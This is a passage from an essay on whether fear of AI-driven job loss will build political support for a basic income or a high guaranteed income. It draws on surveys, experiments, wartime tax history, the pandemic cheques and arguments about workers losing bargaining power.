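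European surveys suggest that some people support redistribution as insurance against losing their income. Thewissen and Rueda (2019) reported that people in routine jobs, which machines can more easily take over, supported redistribution more than others did. The link was stronger among people with higher incomes, who had more to lose. But people rarely demand insurance against a loss they don't expect. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys from North America and Europe and found that most people did not expect AI to replace them in the next few years.

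### Do warnings about automation change minds?

General warnings about automation have mostly failed to increase support for redistribution, as they should if fear of job loss creates that support. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) summarises three experiments in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang made people more aware of workplace automation. This did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

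Zhang and Anil Menon later told American adults that AI would cause widespread job loss by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the 2,440 participants became slightly more anxious when the date was closer, but their support for retraining or a basic income hardly changed.

Information about a person's own risk seems to have more effect than a vague warning about the whole economy. Naked Capitalism's *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) reports that fear of automation led workers to want higher taxes and more redistribution. In the underlying experiment, Golin and Rauh found that the change came mostly from people who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought. These workers also became more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to plan to retrain. This fits the insurance theory well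 and helps explain why vague warnings have so little effect.

Other studies find that worried workers would rather keep their jobs than be compensated for losing them. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found that people concerned about technology wanted to slow it down, with little sign that they wanted more compensation. In a 2025 experiment, Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model doing the most common core task of their occupation. The workers became more supportive of automation taxes and AI regulation, but not of ordinary redistribution.

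For the experiment in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested political messages on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among people who saw no message, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. A fictional politician's statement that AI would destroy jobs raised this by 6.7 percentage points, and a statement that AI would create jobs lowered it by 2.6 points. Yet both statements increased support for redistribution by similar amounts, so people may have been responding more to the topic than to the threat of job loss.

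The messages did not mobilise people either. About 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition on AI and automation, but only about 3 percent did. Optimistic or balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points, and the pessimistic one did not produce a surge of signatures. Battiston and colleagues suggest that politicians have little to gain from campaigning on AI. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found a further difficulty in an experiment in the United States and Germany. Scientific information about automation made people less worried on average, but it moved their policy demands in opposite directions, depending on their prior beliefs.

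These experiments are good evidence that advocates cannot build a majority for a basic income now by describing what AI might do in the future, but they cannot reproduce the experience of losing a job or watching colleagues lose theirs.

### Fairness and the taxes of the world wars

For their 2016 book *Taxing the Rich*, the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied taxes on top incomes and inheritances in 20 countries over two centuries. They found that the largest increases came during the world wars, especially in countries that drafted huge armies. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918, and reached 94 percent in 1944. Neither rising inequality nor the spread of voting rights reliably led to high rates.

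Scheve and Stasavage explain heavy wartime taxes on the rich with what they call compensatory arguments. Governments were conscripting ordinary men while many owners of capital stayed at home and profited from war production, and taxing the rich heavily made the burden less unequal. The argument lost force when armies became smaller and professional. Still, the taxes lasted well beyond the wars. The top American rate stayed at about 90 percent until 1963 and did not fall below 70 percent until the 1980s.

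Supporters of an AI dividend could also make a compensatory argument. Developers trained their models on books, articles, computer code and online conversations that millions of people wrote, mostly without paying the writers. If everyone helped to build AI, they could all claim a share of the profits. This argument fits the survey that Ramamurti reports, in which respondents preferred equal ownership of AI systems.

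The comparison with war is weak in several ways, though. Soldiers made an enormous sacrifice because the state ordered them to, whereas someone whose old forum posts trained a model may never have noticed. People also contributed unequally, so a novelist or programmer could argue for royalties based on how much of their work a company used, which would give little to a cook who never posted anything. Much of the material also came from people in other countries, and an American dividend would leave them out.

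Job loss might be a better argument for redistribution than training data. If a government gave AI companies subsidies and light regulation to stay ahead of a rival country, and workers lost their jobs as a result, those workers would bear the burden of a national goal while shareholders profited. That is closer to what happened in wartime. The argument would persuade more people if the government had visibly favoured the companies and if the job losses spread across many occupations.

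### What the pandemic cheques show about emergencies

In March 2020, within weeks of the first pandemic closures, a Republican president and Senate approved cash payments to most of the population. The Senate vote was 96 to 0. Most adults received $1,200, and many had the money by mid-April. Congress approved another $600 in December and $1,400 the following March.

The same emergency shows how a government in a hurry can turn wage-linked support into a flat payment. Congress wanted to replace workers' lost wages, but many states' old computer systems could not easily calculate a percentage of each person's wages. So Congress added $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefit, and most recipients received more than they had earned at work.

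AI is unlikely to recreate those conditions. The pandemic closed businesses everywhere at once, the government told people to stay at home, and everyone expected the closures to end. Few people could blame the unemployed for being out of work. Congress also borrowed the money, so it did not have to ask voters to pay more tax, but a permanent payment could not rely on borrowing. The three cheques totalled $3,200 per adult, just over three months of the benchmark basic income.

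The expanded child tax credit shows that a payment is hard to keep once an emergency fades. In March 2021 Democrats raised the credit from $2,000 per child to as much as $3,600 for one year and extended the full amount to parents with little or no income. Families received part of it monthly from July to December. Child poverty, on the Census Bureau's broader measure, fell to 5.2 percent in 2021. Democrats needed all their Senate votes to renew the expansion, but Senator Joe Manchin objected to its cost and lack of a work requirement. The expansion lapsed, and child poverty rose to 12.4 percent in 2022. Congress kept the older credit, which gives little or nothing to parents without earnings.

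New government cheques would be most likely in a recession in which companies replaced many workers with AI. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, predicts a serious political backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. In past elections, the president's party has lost about one point of the vote for each one-point rise in unemployment, so a two-point rise could decide a close presidential race. The essay describes its two-point threshold as a guess.

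A two-point rise in the unemployment rate would mean about 3.4 million more unemployed Americans. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add less than one point in any year, so on its forecast a sudden crisis of this kind would occur only if an ordinary recession came at the same time. In an AI boom, unlike a normal recession, the rich would be gaining. Free Systems argues that the New Deal reforms of the 1930s were possible partly because the Depression had hurt the financial elite as well. Voters shut out of a boom might be angrier than voters in a slump, but the people they wanted to tax would have more money to spend on resisting.

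### When status loss helps the radical right

Voters who lose out from automation do not always turn to parties that promise redistribution. Jacobs (2026), a researcher at Oxford and Google DeepMind, writes in *What is Work For?* that workers threatened by earlier waves of automation often moved towards right-wing populist parties, many of which did not favour larger welfare payments. Generous benefits did little to prevent this shift.

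One explanation is status, since a worker can be fully compensated in money and still feel that people like him have lost their place in society. The political scientist Thomas Kurer followed workers in several European countries and reported in 2020 that support for the populist right grew mainly among people who still held declining routine jobs, rather than among those who had already lost them. These jobholders were not poor enough to need a benefit, so offering them one did not address their fear. Office workers who watch AI take over part of their profession could be in a similar position.

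*Misattributed Blame*, a study of attitudes to globalisation, argues that people whose economic worries come from automation often blame foreign competition instead and demand policies that do not help them. This mistake is hard to correct. In Zhang's three experiments, as Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) recounts, people remained opposed to immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater threat to jobs.

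AI has not yet clearly pushed voters towards right-wing or populist parties. Jacobs surveyed 8,234 people in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India and found no significant link between expecting to lose one's job to AI and intending to vote for such a party. In Britain, workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were more likely to call the political and economic system rigged, and some of them also favoured more redistribution. The survey cannot show whether fear of AI caused these views, but it suggests that such voters are still open both to right-wing or populist parties and to parties that promise redistribution.

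### Would workers lose their power along with their jobs?

The argument so far assumes that voters can get redistribution once enough of them want it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give a reason to doubt this in their work on the origins of democracy. They argue that nineteenth-century European elites gave poorer men the vote because they feared revolution. A promise of better treatment would not have been enough, since the elites could have broken it once the threat passed. The vote gave poorer people lasting power to enforce the promise.

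If ordinary people gained influence partly because others needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, AI could weaken that influence. Bookkeepers, for example, would have little leverage in a strike if software could do their work. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this reasoning to whole societies. It argues that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's participation. As AI replaces that participation, institutions could gradually serve those interests less, even if no AI system ever seized power.

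*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. Some oil-rich governments can fund themselves from oil, so they have little financial reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. A government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies could end up in the same position. The US federal government is far from that today, because it still depends mainly on individual income and payroll taxes.

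A small finding from Jacobs is consistent with this. He asked workers what share of their salary they would need as a guaranteed income to leave their jobs voluntarily. Those who thought AI was more likely to replace them asked for less. The difference was only two to four percentage points for a typical increase in perceived risk, and pessimism might explain both answers, but we would expect this result if workers felt they were losing bargaining power.

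People without jobs can still vote. Retired Americans cannot strike, yet politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. Meltzer and Richard use a model that predicts taxes will rise as more people live without wages, and they note that pensioners have had this effect in the past. If most adults in a country depended on a universal payment, a very large group of voters would be determined to protect it.

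This is a strong reply as long as elections remain free and governments obey the results. But pensioners have allies that the permanently jobless might lack, because most workers expect to retire. Pensioners can also say that they paid for their benefits. A payment can also lose value without anyone abolishing it, as Alaska's dividend did even though voters there kept their rights. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their own profits.

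The danger of waiting is therefore a good reason to set the rules for a payment early, while employers still need workers. Free Systems doubts this can be done, arguing that lasting social contracts come from conflict between groups with power, and that the public will not accept one that AI companies have written before anybody knows who will lose. It proposes instead to measure job losses better and pass commitments that take effect automatically if unemployment reaches a set level. Voters might agree to such a law now because it would cost them nothing unless the losses came. Like Anthropic's plan, the law would also need a trigger for falling wages.

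### Which payment each motive favours

| Motive or condition | Basic income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The median voter could gain at present incomes | Needs an economy about twice as rich |
| Insurance | Replaces too little of most salaries | Replaces an average wage, but costs more than insurance |
| Fairness | Fits an equal dividend from AI profits | Needs far more than AI companies now earn |
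| Emergency | Congress has sent similar sums for a few months | One month costs more than all three pandemic cheques |
| Workers' bargaining power | Could start while employers still need workers | Would probably start after they stop |

Jacobs's survey suggests that people would typically give up their jobs for a payment of roughly 60 to 80 percent of their salary, depending on what they valued about their work. A basic income of $12,000 would be enough only for someone earning $20,000 or less. A high income of $60,000 would be enough for the average private-sector worker, and for others earning up to $75,000 if they wanted 80 percent of their salary or $100,000 if they wanted 60 percent. But one worker in five would refuse to leave even for 120 percent of their salary, and no flat payment that the economy could afford would persuade an engineer earning $180,000.

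Voters could support a basic income that is too small to replace a salary. A bookkeeper who has moved from a $68,000 job to one at $40,000 could want an extra $12,000 a year. She would also still have influence beyond her vote, because she would have an employer, could join a union and would pay taxes that the government needs. A self-interested majority for a universal high income would appear mainly after the median voter had little or no wage left. By then, people would have to rely almost entirely on their votes to win the payment and keep it.
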